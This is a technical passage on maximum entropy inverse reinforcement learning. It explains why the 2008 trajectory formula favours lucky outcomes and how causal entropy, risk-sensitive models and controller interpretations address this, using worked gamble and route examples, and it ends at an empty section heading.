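Gleave and Toyer give both explanations in different places. When they introduce causal entropy, they warn that maximising ordinary entropy creates a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. This is correct for joint entropy with fixed odds, which is the case their derivation covers. They later attribute the 2008 formula's bias to the logarithmic penalty for choosing an outcome, which is also correct. But a reader might apply the earlier warning to their RiskyPath example, where it does not explain the bias towards the shortcut. The shortcut's coin flip adds a bonus of only 0.69, against an expected reward of −49.5. With a one-off goal reward and no time penalty, joint entropy with fixed odds gives the shortcut a probability of about 2 in 10²², compared with about one third under the 2008 formula.

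The account in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* is harder to follow because it changes objectives partway through. It derives the exp(total reward) formula by maximising joint entropy with the outcome probabilities left free, and observes that the result holds only in deterministic environments. It then multiplies by the transition probabilities without saying what the new formula maximises. It notes that the agent now seems to optimise its reward plus the sum of log T, which penalises improbable outcomes. But the next subsection says causal entropy fixes the method by removing a "bonus entropy" that draws policies towards highly random states. This bonus has the opposite sign to the penalty, and only the penalty is in the 2008 formula.

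The survey supplies the missing step later in the same chapter. Maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, and a modeller can switch to another reference distribution by adding its log as a feature with a weight of 1. Adding log T this way turns joint entropy with free odds into the relative entropy objective behind the 2008 formula.

The survey also says the standard method implicitly uses conditional entropy. This can't be right if it means the uncertainty of the actions given the states, because that uncertainty is zero for every policy in gamble A. The method would then maximise expected reward alone, which describes an agent without noise, and that agent never accepts.

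Equation 3 of the 2008 paper does maximise a different conditional entropy, that of the trajectory given the outcome sample, if the agent's choices can depend on that sample. The solution is then the deterministic formula within each sample, which is Equation 3, with its 48.0% acceptance rate. Ziebart and colleagues say they use the maximum entropy distribution of paths "conditioned on the transition distribution", and may have meant this entropy. Equation 4, the formula they used for their computations, maximises something else.

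In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues correctly explain that, under Equation 4, the agent appears to choose its next state by incurring a log-probability penalty, which lets it ignore the true randomness of the transitions. Levine's tutorial gives the same explanation, describing an agent that controls the dynamics but is penalised for doing so.

Subtracting each action's transition entropy from its reward would not repair the 2008 formula, although someone who relied on the noise explanation might try it. On gamble A, this would lower the predicted acceptance rate only from 90.9% to 83.4%. It would also create a bias against harmless randomness, since the agent would roll the die 14.3% of the time instead of half the time.

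## Modelling actions given only what the agent knew

A correct fix must change what the optimisation can adjust. Ziebart and colleagues, in their 2010 paper, take the transition probabilities as given and search only over the agent's action probabilities. Each action may depend on what has happened so far but not on what happens later. The resulting method, maximum causal entropy IRL, recovers the true rewards of +3 and −5 from gambles A and B.

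### Fixing the outcomes

A trajectory's probability depends on the policy π(a|s) and the transition probabilities T(s'|s,a). The 2010 method takes the transition probabilities as given and chooses only the policy, maximising causal entropy subject to matching the demonstrated feature averages. If the Lagrange multipliers on these constraints are read as reward weights, the resulting policy maximises expected reward plus causal entropy.

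Ziebart and colleagues call this problem convex, which means that a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Gleave and Toyer say it is not convex in general. Both are correct because they are using different variables. The feature averages are linear in the product of the action probabilities along a trajectory, but not in the separate probabilities π(a|s), because these are multiplied together.

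### A two-step problem

Suppose an agent can stay outside a room for a reward of 0 or enter for a reward of −1. Inside, a host flips a fair coin to decide whether to offer gamble A or gamble B. The agent sees which gamble it has been offered and then accepts or declines.

The calculation starts with the last decision. If action a has expected reward q(a), the agent chooses π to maximise

Σₐ π(a) · (q(a) − log π(a))

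Let V = log Σₐ exp q(a). The numbers exp(q(a) − V) are positive and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution over actions. Rewriting the sum in terms of this distribution gives

V − KL(π ‖ exp(q − V))

This is largest when the KL divergence is zero, so the best policy is π(a) = exp(q(a) − V), and the decision is worth V to the agent. Levine derives the policy the same way.

For gamble A, V = log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313, and the agent accepts 26.9% of the time. For gamble B, V = log(1 + e²·²) = 2.305, and the agent accepts 90.0% of the time.

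The agent cannot influence which gamble the host offers, so being inside is worth the plain average of these two values, 1.309. After the entrance fee, entering is worth 0.309. The first decision has the same form as the last one, so the agent enters with probability σ(0.309) = 57.7%. The 2008 formula gives 84.7% because it treats the agent as able to influence both the host's coin and the result of the gamble.

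### The general recursion

The same argument works backwards through any number of steps and gives the risk-neutral backup:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σₛ′ T(s'|s,a) · V(s')

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

In a final state, V equals that state's reward. Ziebart and colleagues note that replacing the soft maximum over actions with an ordinary maximum gives value iteration, the standard method for computing an optimal policy.

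The 2010 method requires only a small change to the 2008 code. The backward pass averages log Z(s') over the possible next states instead of Z(s'). The forward pass already used the true transition probabilities, so it can stay the same. The exact algorithm of 2020 made the two passes agree by changing the forward pass to match the optimistic policy. The 2010 method changed the policy instead, and of the two fixes, this is the one that describes the demonstrator.

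Ziebart and colleagues also solve a continuous version with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic rewards. There, the amount of noise changes V only by a constant, so it doesn't affect the policy. Under the optimistic backup, it would affect the policy. Suppose an agent aims at position m, noise with variance σ² shifts where it lands, and landing at z is worth −d·z². The expected value is −d·m² minus a constant, while the optimistic value is −d·m²/(1 + 2dσ²) minus a constant. If d and σ² are both 1, the optimistic backup cuts the penalty for aiming away from zero to a third of its true size. The modelled agent therefore steers less carefully as the noise increases.

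They tested the continuous version on a simulated helicopter, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long, and then computed the best controller for the learned cost. With quadratic costs, this controller is guaranteed to do at least as well on average as the demonstrations under the true cost, and it often did better. A maximum margin method did poorly because no cost function made the imperfect demonstrations optimal.

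### Luck in the likelihood

The log-probability of a trajectory ζ in the causal model is

log P(ζ) = Σₜ (Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ)) + Σₜ log T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

In Equation 4, the outcomes that occurred enter through the total reward as well as the log T terms, so a learner still treats luck as evidence about the reward function. The log T terms alone don't explain the improvement, because they are constants both here and in Equation 4 when a learner compares reward functions.

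The earlier rival hypothesis, on which losing gamble A is worth +5 instead of −5, shows how much this matters. In the causal model, a loss and a win each favour the rival by a factor of about 3.7. In the 2008 model, a loss favours the rival by a factor of about 2,850, while a win counts against it by a factor of 7.7. The 2008 model therefore treats an unlucky coin toss as nearly the same evidence as a deliberate press of a button worth −5, for which the factor is 2,700.

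### Recovering the rewards

With unlimited data on both gambles, the causal learner's log-odds of accepting give the two earlier equations for x, the reward for winning, and y, the reward for losing. The only solution to these equations is the true rewards, x = 3 and y = −5.

For one-step gambles, fitting the causal model is an ordinary logistic regression that uses the chances of winning and losing to predict whether the agent accepts. With 1,000 offers of each gamble, the standard errors are about 0.13 for x and 0.21 for y. The estimates are less precise when the gambles have similar odds. If gamble B offered a 55% chance of winning instead of 90%, the standard error of x − y, whose true value is 8, would rise from about 0.3 to 1.9.

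Gamble A alone determines only the average of the two rewards, so the pair that a causal learner finds depends on where it starts. If it starts both rewards at zero and follows the gradient, it stops at −1 and −1, because every step changes both by the same amount. The exact 2008 likelihood gives the same two values, but as its only solution. The causal learner's values are not a sound basis for valuing a gamble with other odds.

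Ziebart and colleagues also prove a guarantee about predictions. If the transition probabilities are known and the feature averages are correct, the causal entropy distribution has the smallest possible worst-case log loss when it is used to forecast each action from what has happened so far. They add that maximising joint or conditional entropy and then averaging over future states does not provide this guarantee.

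On the two gambles, the causal model's average log loss per choice is 0.453, the lowest any model could achieve because the demonstrator's choices are partly random. The exact 2008 fit has a loss of 0.645, only slightly better than the 0.693 from giving each option a probability of one half. In his thesis, Ziebart extended the causal approach to multi-player games and applied it to several weeks of data on indoor pedestrian movement.

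### Bad luck in small samples

The causal method is usually described either as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated actions or as matching the demonstrated feature averages. Gleave and Toyer prove that both descriptions lead to the same rewards if the demonstrated outcomes follow the true transition probabilities. They warn that outcomes in a finite sample might not follow those probabilities exactly, so luck can again affect the inferred rewards.

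Suppose the demonstrator gets 1,000 offers of each gamble and accepts A 269 times and B 900 times. On average, it would win 944.5 times and lose 224.5. Suppose it is unlucky, by about two standard deviations, and wins 919 times and loses 250.

| Method | Implied acceptance of A | Implied acceptance of B | Reward for winning | Reward for losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the choices | 26.9% | 90.0% | 3.00 | −5.00 |
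| Matching the raw totals | 33.3% | 83.6% | 2.21 | −3.60 |

The bad luck does not affect the likelihood. A learner that matches the raw totals can't change the odds, so it can only fit the extra losses with a reward that makes the demonstrator accept the worse gamble more often, which means the reward understates how bad losing is.

The remedy is to calculate the demonstrator's totals from its choices and the known odds. For example, the 269 acceptances of A count as 134.5 wins and 134.5 losses, however the coin landed. Ziebart and colleagues recommend calculating the demonstrated averages under the known dynamics for the related reason that some policy can then always match them. The method in their 2008 footnote has a similar purpose, but for these gambles the totals can be calculated without repeated refitting.

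### Conditioning on the future

Conditional random fields, a standard family of models for labelling sequences such as text, condition on the whole sequence of states, including those that come after an action. This is reasonable for labelling a finished sentence, where the later words are already known. Ziebart and colleagues argue that it doesn't suit an agent that learns each state only on reaching it.

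For example, a commuter decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella when there is a 50% chance of rain. The reward is −5 for being caught in the rain without one, −1 for carrying one on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is −0.5 for carrying the umbrella and −2.5 for leaving it at home, so a noisy risk-neutral commuter carries it σ(2) = 88.1% of the time. This rate is the same whether or not it later rains.

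With the true rewards, a model that conditions on the whole sequence predicts that the commuter carries the umbrella on 99.3% of days that turn out rainy and 26.9% of days that turn out dry, as if the commuter knew the weather in advance. Fitting this model to the commuter's behaviour is worse, because it gives the wrong rewards. The commuter carries the umbrella 88.1% of the time in both kinds of weather, so the inferred reward for carrying is 2 higher than for not carrying, whether or not it rains. The true differences are +5 in the rain and −1 when it is dry.

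A causal learner would infer only that the two differences average 2. It could find each one by also using data from days with a different forecast. On mornings with a 10% chance of rain, the commuter carries the umbrella 40.1% of the time, and the two rates together give differences of +5 and −1.

### The action-based model and the three routes

The action-based model, which Ziebart and colleagues compared with theirs in 2008, is easy to confuse with the causal model because both assign probabilities to actions without using information from the future. But the action-based model values what comes after an action using Q*, the expected reward of acting perfectly from then on, while the causal model uses V, the soft maximum over later actions.

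The action-based model handles random outcomes correctly because it averages over them before taking the exponential. For gamble A, it gives the correct 26.9%. But it goes wrong when one decision leads to others, as with the three equally good routes from A to B. Q* is the same on both sides of the first fork, so the single route on one side gets as much probability as the two routes on the other side combined. On the return trip, the forks come in a different order, so the same three routes get different probabilities.

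The action-based model can also make a better route less probable than a worse one. Suppose one of the two routes behind the second fork is worth 0.2 more than the other routes. The action-based model gives this better route a probability of 30.2% and the lone route 45.0%. The causal model gives the better route 37.9% and each of the others 31.0%.

The table adds the entrance-fee problem, where the faults of both earlier models can appear.

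| Model | Takes the lone route | Accepts gamble A | Pays to enter the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based | 50% | 26.9% | 52.5% |
| 2008 formula | 33.3% | 90.9% | 84.7% |
| Causal entropy | 33.3% | 26.9% | 57.7% |

The action-based model is also harder to fit. In their 2009 paper, Ziebart and colleagues point out that its likelihood can have several local maxima, so a learner may settle on the wrong one. The local maxima arise because the maximum in Q* switches from one route to another as the reward weights change.

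It is less clear that equal thirds are always right for the routes. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers two routes that differ only in a trivial stretch near the end. A traveller would hardly think of these as separate options, so probabilities close to 50%, 25% and 25% seem more plausible. The causal model can't produce these probabilities, because in a deterministic world its odds between two routes depend only on their rewards.

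The paper's solution amounts to giving each state its own noise level μ(s), which the learner estimates along with the reward:

V(s) = μ(s) · log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/μ(s))

If μ is 1 everywhere, the generalised model is the ordinary causal model. As μ at the second fork falls from 1 towards zero, the extra route adds less to the value of that fork, and the lone route's share rises from a third towards a half, reaching 41.4% at μ = 0.5. The causal model's treatment of similar options is a weakness, but it is unrelated to random outcomes. The generalised model still averages V over those outcomes in the same way.

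### Equality in deterministic worlds

In the causal model, log π(a|s) equals r(s,a) plus the expected V of the next state, minus V(s). Define the luck of a step as V(s') − E[V(s')], the amount by which the next state turned out better than expected. Each step then satisfies

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s) − luck

Adding up the steps cancels every V except the first and the last, and the last is the final state's reward. The result is

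log P(ζ) = R(ζ) − total luck + Σₜ log T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) − V(s₀)

If each action has one certain result, the luck is zero and every T along a possible trajectory is 1. The probability of a trajectory is then P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ))/exp V(s₀), which is the 2008 formula with Z = exp V(s₀). Gleave and Toyer's proof uses the same cancellation. It assumes a known starting state because using a single normalising constant for all starting states would change how often each one occurs, which the causal model never does.

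When outcomes are random, the same equation differs from Equation 4, apart from the constant, only by the correction, which subtracts the luck from the total reward. In gamble A, accepting is worth −1 on average, so a win has luck of +4 and a loss has luck of −4. Subtracting the luck gives both trajectories a reward of −1, so they are equally probable again.

### Levine's variational version

Levine gets the same policy by starting from the filter that keeps only agents whose time steps all count as optimal. On gamble A, the filter keeps 27.5% of agents that act at random, and the log of 0.275 is −1.29.

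Variational inference approximates a difficult distribution by the closest member q of a simpler family. It does this by maximising a lower bound on the log-probability of what was observed, which here is that the agent passed the filter. Levine's remedy of fixing the dynamics amounts to choosing a family in which only the action probabilities can vary. The transition terms in the bound then cancel, and what is left, up to a constant, is

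E_q[ Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) − log q(aₜ|sₜ) ]

This bound is expected reward plus causal entropy, so the best q is the causal policy. On gamble A, the bound reaches −3.38, which is 2.09 below −1.29. That gap is the KL divergence of the demonstrator's trajectories from the filtered ones.

If q could also change the odds of the coin, the gap would close completely, but the optimistic policy would return. A richer family would therefore make the policy worse here, whereas in most uses of variational inference it would improve on a simple one by reducing the gap. The restriction on q represents what the agent can control, so it would be needed even if exact inference took no computation.

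### When the agent knew less than the learner

Levine notes that the same framework can restrict a policy to depend on only part of the state. Ziebart and colleagues do this in their 2010 paper for a simulated mechanic who repairs a car without knowing which part has failed. The mechanic sees only the results of tests and earlier repairs, so the researchers maximise the causal entropy of the mechanic's actions given those observations, and average over the hidden faults when calculating probabilities and expected features.

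The learner also has to model correctly what the demonstrator knew. Suppose the demonstrator can't tell gamble A from gamble B and knows only that they are equally likely. Accepting then has an expected reward of 0.6, and the demonstrator accepts each gamble 64.6% of the time. A learner that accounts for this can infer that 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.6, which is true but doesn't determine either reward.

A learner that wrongly assumes the demonstrator could tell the gambles apart observes log-odds of 0.6 for both. Its two equations have the unique solution x = y = 0.6, so it infers that the demonstrator likes losing as much as winning, even though it uses the causal model with the correct odds for both gambles.

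## Agents whom the 2008 formula describes correctly

The errors in the earlier examples come from applying the 2008 formula to a risk-neutral agent that knows the odds and can't change them. However, Equation 4 is exactly right for an agent that can give up reward to change the odds, and Equation 3 is right for one that knows in advance how the coin will land. An agent that likes risk makes the choices that Equation 4 predicts, but its outcomes still follow the actual odds.

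### An agent that can pay to change the odds

Todorov studies agents of this kind in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* because their problems are unusually easy to solve. Each state has passive dynamics, which are the transition probabilities when nobody interferes. Instead of choosing from a list of actions, the agent, called a "controller", can replace these with any other probabilities over the same next states, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the passive ones. The values follow a nonlinear recursion, but their exponentials follow the same linear recursion as Z in the 2008 distribution, so standard linear algebra can solve for them.

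Todorov explains the cost as a payment. Before each transition, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, equal to the log of the ratio of the state's new probability to its passive one. It then pays the price of the state that occurs, or collects money if that price is negative. The average payment is the KL divergence.

Suppose that in gamble A the passive dynamics are to decline half the time and to win and lose a quarter of the time each. The best probabilities for the controller are 9.1% for declining, 90.9% for winning and 0.03% for losing, the same as in Equation 4. The penalty for changing the odds subtracts 1.29 from the controller's reward when it wins, but adds 1.71 when it declines and 6.71 when it loses. The result is 1.71 whatever happens, so the controller cannot gain by changing the odds further.

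Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) showed in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* that the 2008 method's deterministic formula gives the trajectories of a controller in this theory whose passive dynamics are uniform. They considered uniformity a serious restriction for physical systems, which often have useful dynamics of their own. Equation 4 relaxes this restriction because its transition probabilities act as part of the passive dynamics.

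Dvijotham and Todorov emphasise that a controller's behaviour determines its costs uniquely once the passive dynamics are known, which is not true of a policy in an ordinary MDP. In gamble A, the controller wins 10.04 times as often as it declines, whereas the passive ratio is one half. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives e³, so winning is worth 3. The same calculation for losses gives −5. An observer can recover both rewards from gamble A alone, which is impossible with the risk-neutral demonstrator. This would take a lot of data, though, because the controller loses only about 3 times in 10,000 offers.

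Dvijotham and Todorov also tried their method on an ordinary agent in a grid world. The agent had one action for each neighbouring cell, and each action moved it to the intended cell 90% of the time and to one of the other neighbours otherwise. The policy they inferred from the optimal policy's exact visit frequencies had an expected cost 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it on a grid of size 40. They offer no guarantee that this works in general. It probably worked here because an agent with a 90% success rate can nearly choose its next cell. Their construction also requires as many actions as possible next states, so it does not apply to gamble A, which has two actions and three outcomes.

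The controller is a more natural model in continuous physical problems. For example, a helmsman holding a course while gusts push the boat sideways can shift the distribution of where the boat goes next, because the rudder and the gusts act on the same variable. If the gusts have variance σ², the KL cost of a push u is u²/(2σ²), an ordinary quadratic cost of effort. The same push therefore has a higher cost in calmer weather. Dvijotham and Todorov acknowledge that this link between noise and cost is unusual, but point out that rescaling the other costs can compensate for it.

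### An agent that knows more than the observer

Equation 3 fits an agent that knows every random outcome in advance. Such agents are rare, but agents often know something about the outcomes that the observer doesn't, as when a trader has a tip or a driver has heard a traffic report.

Suppose the agent who is offered gamble A gets a tip about the coin that is right 80% of the time, whichever way the coin will land. When the tip predicts a win, accepting has an expected reward of 1.4, and the agent accepts 80.2% of the time. When the tip predicts a loss, the expected reward is −3.4, and the agent accepts 3.2% of the time. Overall, the agent accepts 41.7% of offers and wins 77.7% of the gambles it accepts.

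The causal model gives these figures if the observer records the tip as part of the state, but neither 2008 equation does. An observer who uses the causal model without knowing about the tip would infer from the 41.7% that gamble A is worth −0.33 on average, instead of −1. The high win rate is a sign that the observer's model is missing something, but a method that uses only the choices would not take it into account.

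### An agent that likes risk

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that maximises its certain equivalent, the sure reward that it finds exactly as good as the gamble it faces. They assume constant risk sensitivity, so adding the same amount to every outcome adds that amount to the certain equivalent. This leads to exponential utility, the valuation behind Ito and Kashima's scale of attitudes to risk. With β for their −η, a gamble with payoff R is worth

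(1/β) · log E[exp(βR)]

The agent seeks risk when β is positive and avoids it when β is negative. With β = 1, this is the optimistic backup, so an agent whose choices have the usual noise accepts gamble A 90.9% of the time. The coin is still fair, so the agent loses half of the gambles it accepts.

The KL identity explains why this agent and the controller make the same choices. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) describes risk-sensitive control as a game with a second player who can change the transition probabilities, subject to a KL penalty. This player helps a risk-seeking agent and opposes a risk-averse one. The risk-seeking agent therefore values gamble A as if a partner would bias the coin in its favor, even though no partner exists.

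An agent matches the 2008 policy only if its β is exactly 1, measured in units set by the agent's noise. If the agent became half as noisy, its appetite for risk per dollar would have to double for the formula to stay right. There is no obvious reason for people's noise and appetite for risk to be linked in this way.

Algorithm 1 of the 2008 paper is also correct for the risk-seeker. It combines the optimistic policy with the true transition probabilities, which is how this agent behaves. With unlimited data from gambles A and B, the only rewards that match the agent's totals are the true +3 and −5. The exact algorithm of Snoswell and colleagues would be wrong for this agent, although it is right for the controller.

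Even so, the reward for losing would be nearly impossible to estimate in practice. If losing were worth −50 instead of −5, the risk-seeker's acceptance rate for gamble A would fall by less than 0.003 percentage points. An observer who already knew the reward for winning would have to see about 100 million offers of gamble A before that difference equaled one standard error.

### How data tell the agents apart

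With the true rewards, the agents behave as follows on gamble A.

| Agent | Accepts | Wins, of accepted gambles | Wins, of all offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral demonstrator | 26.9% | 50% | 13.4% |
| Controller | 90.9% | 99.97% | 90.9% |
| Agent with full foreknowledge | 48.0% | 99.3% | 47.6% |
| Noisy risk-seeker | 90.9% | 50% | 45.5% |

Only the controller matches the full 2008 distribution. An observer who sees only choices can't tell the controller from the risk-seeker, but one who also sees a few results can. The controller almost always wins ten accepted gambles in a row, while the risk-seeker does so about once in a thousand tries.

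The last column distinguishes control from foreknowledge. Foreknowledge alone can't raise wins above half of all offers, so an agent that wins 90.9% of them must be influencing the coin. If the observer can also see how the coin would have landed on declined offers, those results help tell the two apart, because the coin would have won only 4.6% of the offers that the agent with full foreknowledge declines.

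These comparisons become harder when the rewards are unknown, as in IRL. A controller with rewards of 0.60 for winning and −4.35 for losing would fit the foreknowing agent's results on gamble A equally well. Gamble B, which has a 90% chance of winning, distinguishes the two, because the foreknowing agent accepts it 85.8% of the time and that controller would accept it only 62.2%.

The risk-seeker and the risk-neutral demonstrator are harder to tell apart, since both win as often as the odds predict. The risk-seeker accepts gamble B 94.8% of the time. A causal learner can reproduce the risk-seeker's acceptance rates on both gambles with rewards of 3.04 for winning and 1.57 for losing, so it would conclude that the agent enjoys losing.

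A third gamble, with the same prizes and a 10% chance of winning, exposes the mistake. These learned rewards predict 84.8% acceptance, but the risk-seeker accepts 66.8% of the time. As the chance of winning changes, the log-odds of accepting follow a straight line for the risk-neutral demonstrator, while the odds themselves do for the risk-seeker. Two gambles fit either pattern, so at least three are needed to tell the demonstrators apart.

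### When the demonstrator is cautious or misinformed

The causal method also assumes that the demonstrator is risk-neutral and knows the true odds. When either assumption is false, the method attributes the resulting difference in behavior to the rewards.

Suppose first that a person dislikes risk, with β = −0.2 and the usual noise. Winning is still worth +3 and losing −5, but the person accepts gamble A only 7.9% of the time and gamble B 79.2% of the time. A causal learner fits both rates perfectly with rewards of 2.28 for winning and −7.19 for losing, which represent the person's caution as a greater dislike of losing.

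A planner using these rewards would still make some correct decisions. For example, it would decline a gamble with a 70% chance of winning, as the person would prefer. The error matters when there is no risk. The planner would accept a penalty of 6 to avoid a certain loss, although that loss is equivalent to a penalty of only 5 for the person.

Suppose a risk-neutral person wrongly believes that gamble A's coin wins 75% of the time, but knows the odds of gamble B. Accepting A seems worth 1 to this person, who therefore accepts it 73.1% of the time. A causal learner that uses the true odds infers rewards of 2.5 for winning and −0.5 for losing. A planner with these rewards would accept gamble A, and even a gamble with a 25% chance of winning.

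A planner acting for the cautious person should arguably respect the caution, since it may be part of what the person wants. But the misinformed person would act differently after learning the true odds, so copying their choices doesn't serve them.

An observer can't tell which case applies from choices on a single gamble. A person who accepts gamble A 7.9% of the time might be risk-averse with β = −0.2. They might instead be risk-neutral and well informed, with a reward of −7.91 for losing. Or they might have the original rewards and believe that the chance of winning is only 31.8%.

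Other choices can distinguish these explanations. Someone for whom a loss is worth −7.91 would usually give up 6 to avoid a certain loss, and the others usually would not. Swapping the winning and losing sides of the coin identifies the person with the mistaken belief, who now thinks the chance of winning is 68.2% and accepts the bet 61.2% of the time. The other two still accept it 7.9% of the time. An observer who can only watch everyday behaviour may never see such choices.

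### Methods that learn attitudes to risk

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, assume the rewards are known and estimate the agent's attitude to risk. Their model comes from prospect theory, a psychological theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly. A gain of size y has value k₊ · y^ζ₊, and a loss of size y has value −k₋ · y^ζ₋. The multipliers k₊ and k₋ set how much losses weigh against gains, and the exponents ζ₊ and ζ₋ set the attitude to risk for gains and for losses. People are typically risk-averse over gains and risk-seeking over losses, and no single β can represent both attitudes.

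They tested the method on simulated agents in a grid world where each move went in the intended direction 93% of the time. They gave the learner the rewards, the reference point and the noise level. They sampled 1,000 trajectories from each of five kinds of agent and fitted the parameters from five random starting points, because the fitting problem can have several local optima. They then compared the true and learned policies by total variation distance, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1. The average distance was between 0.015 and 0.047 with the standard prospect-theory function, and between 0.010 and 0.013 with a smoothed version.

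Similar policies don't guarantee that the parameters are right. In another test, Ratliff and Mazumdar generated data from an agent with the standard function, then fitted both that function and the smoothed one to the data. Both did equally well, each with an average distance of 0.015. This is weak evidence of ambiguity, since the smoothed function was designed to closely match the standard one, but it shows that a good fit can't confirm the function's exact form.

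Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, estimate the attitude to risk and the costs together. They object to exponential utility because mild caution about moderate losses implies extreme caution about large ones. For example, if offered a fair coin flip that could lose them 5, the cautious person with β = −0.2 would accept less than 18% of the time, however large the prize. This is the reverse of the 2008 formula, which barely responds to the size of a loss.

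Their alternative is a coherent risk measure, which evaluates a gamble by its worst average over a set of possible odds called the "risk envelope". A person is risk-neutral if the envelope contains only the true odds, and considers only the worst outcome if it contains all possible odds. For gamble A, an envelope in which the chance of winning ranges from 31.8% to 68.2% gives the same 7.9% acceptance rate as β = −0.2.

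An envelope with a single, wrong set of odds describes a misinformed person. The model can therefore represent both caution and mistaken beliefs, but an observer can't tell from the envelope which one produced it. Singh and colleagues present this as an advantage, because people facing unknown odds are often wary of the uncertainty itself. They assume the person knows which disturbances are possible but not how likely each one is.

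When the costs are known, every observed choice rules out some possible odds, and the remaining set always contains the true envelope. Singh and colleagues prove that the limiting envelope predicts the person's actions exactly if there are unlimited optimal demonstrations and the costs are strictly convex in the person's action. The guarantee covers only predictions for a single decision period.

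When the costs are unknown too, the data constrain the products of cost weights and probabilities. A cost of 10 with a probability of 0.2 contributes as much as a cost of 5 with a probability of 0.4. Variation in the features can help separate the weights from the probabilities, and in one simulation with 200 demonstrations the estimated weights clustered near the true ones, but Singh and colleagues give no general guarantee. The overall scale of the costs can never be identified in their model, so they make the weights sum to 1.

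For longer problems, they use a maximum likelihood method with a soft minimum over the person's actions and the risk measure over disturbances. This method has the same structure as the causal model, with the risk measure in place of the expected value. It keeps the agent's choices separate from chance and still allows for caution, but the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

Ten people drove in a simulator to test the method. Each had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car had a 30% chance each of doing nothing, accelerating or braking, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. From about a minute of driving per person, the method inferred styles ranging from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. It predicted behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible. These results are good evidence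 that risk-neutrality is a poor assumption for such drivers. They can't show whether a driver who kept a long distance disliked risk or overestimated the chance of sudden braking.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) addresses a different kind of randomness, in which the reward for a given state and action is itself random. The method estimates the whole distribution of that reward. It compares the full distributions of the demonstrator's and the learner's total rewards, whereas most methods compare only the averages. The researchers choose the attitude to risk in advance, as an input. In their main experiments, the learner optimizes the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

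One test used a 5-by-5 grid with two goals, one of which had a variable reward. A simulated risk-averse agent chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations, and the method correctly inferred that the other goal's reward was variable. This inference depends on assuming that the agent is risk-averse, because a method that assumed risk neutrality could fit the same ten choices by giving the avoided goal a lower average reward.

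Wu and colleagues also analysed 159 sequences of spontaneous mouse behaviour with simultaneous dopamine recordings. The average rewards they inferred correlated with average dopamine levels at about 0.3. Their reward distributions were also closer in shape to the dopamine fluctuations than those from a Bayesian alternative. The correlation is modest, and dopamine is only an indirect measure of what a mouse values.

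In a simulated running task, going too fast brought a 10% chance of a large penalty. The method scored 3,469, close to the expert's 3,540. Directly copying the expert's actions scored 2,828, and a method that assumes risk-neutrality scored 1,259. However, the researchers had trained the experts with the same kind of risk measure they gave the learner, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the assumed attitude to risk is wrong. They leave a convergence analysis to later work and give no theorem on when behaviour determines the reward distribution.

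## Later methods that kept the trajectory form, and what experiments show

The 2008 and 2010 methods both need the transition probabilities and go through every state on every pass, so they cannot be used for a walking robot, which has continuous states and dynamics that nobody has written down. Later methods run a policy, record what happens, and adjust the reward from the recordings. Several of them kept the trajectory formula because the transition probabilities cancel when a learner works from samples. The learner therefore does not need to know these probabilities, but the bias remains.

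### Reweighting sampled trajectories

Suppose a learner wants the average of some feature under the 2008 distribution but can only run a policy π̃ in the real world. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by giving each sampled trajectory a weight, which is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the sampler. Apart from a constant, the weight is

exp(R(ζ)) · ∏T / (∏π̃ · ∏T) = exp(R(ζ)) / ∏π̃(a|s)

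where each product runs over the steps of the trajectory. The learner needs only the rewards and its own action probabilities.

For example, a sampler might accept gamble A half the time. The weights are then 2 for declining, 40.2 for winning and 0.013 for losing. Wins and losses are equally common in the samples because they come from real flips of a fair coin, but the reweighting reintroduces the 2008 formula's bias, giving the accepted gambles 90.9% of the total weight.

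Relative entropy IRL (2011) has the same target distribution as the 2008 method, except that each trajectory's weight is also multiplied by a baseline policy's action probabilities. If the baseline accepts gamble A only 10% of the time, the gamble is accepted 52.7% of the time under the target, and 99.97% of those accepted gambles still win, as in the 2008 distribution. A cautious baseline lowers the acceptance rate without correcting the odds. The method's optimisation is valid for random outcomes, but only if outcomes are deterministic can the fitted weights be read as the rewards of an agent that can't influence chance.

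Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, improves its sampler while learning the reward. According to Gleave and Toyer, each change to the reward is followed by a few steps of reinforcement learning that move the sampler towards higher expected reward plus entropy. Importance weights correct for the sampler's remaining error, so it never has to be fully trained. In practice, the method also mixes in an approximation of the demonstrator's trajectories and uses a reward network designed for reaching goals. Gleave and Toyer explicitly assume determinism when presenting the method, because it estimates the gradient of the 2008 model.

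The assumption leaves unstated which of the sampler's probabilities go in the denominator. If the learner divides by the action probabilities alone, it gets Equation 4. If it somehow knew the transition probabilities and divided by those too, they would no longer cancel, and the target would be exp(total reward), regardless of how likely each outcome is. Gamble A's acceptance rate would then be 95.3%, and neither version gives the demonstrator's rate of 26.9%.

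### The weights measure luck

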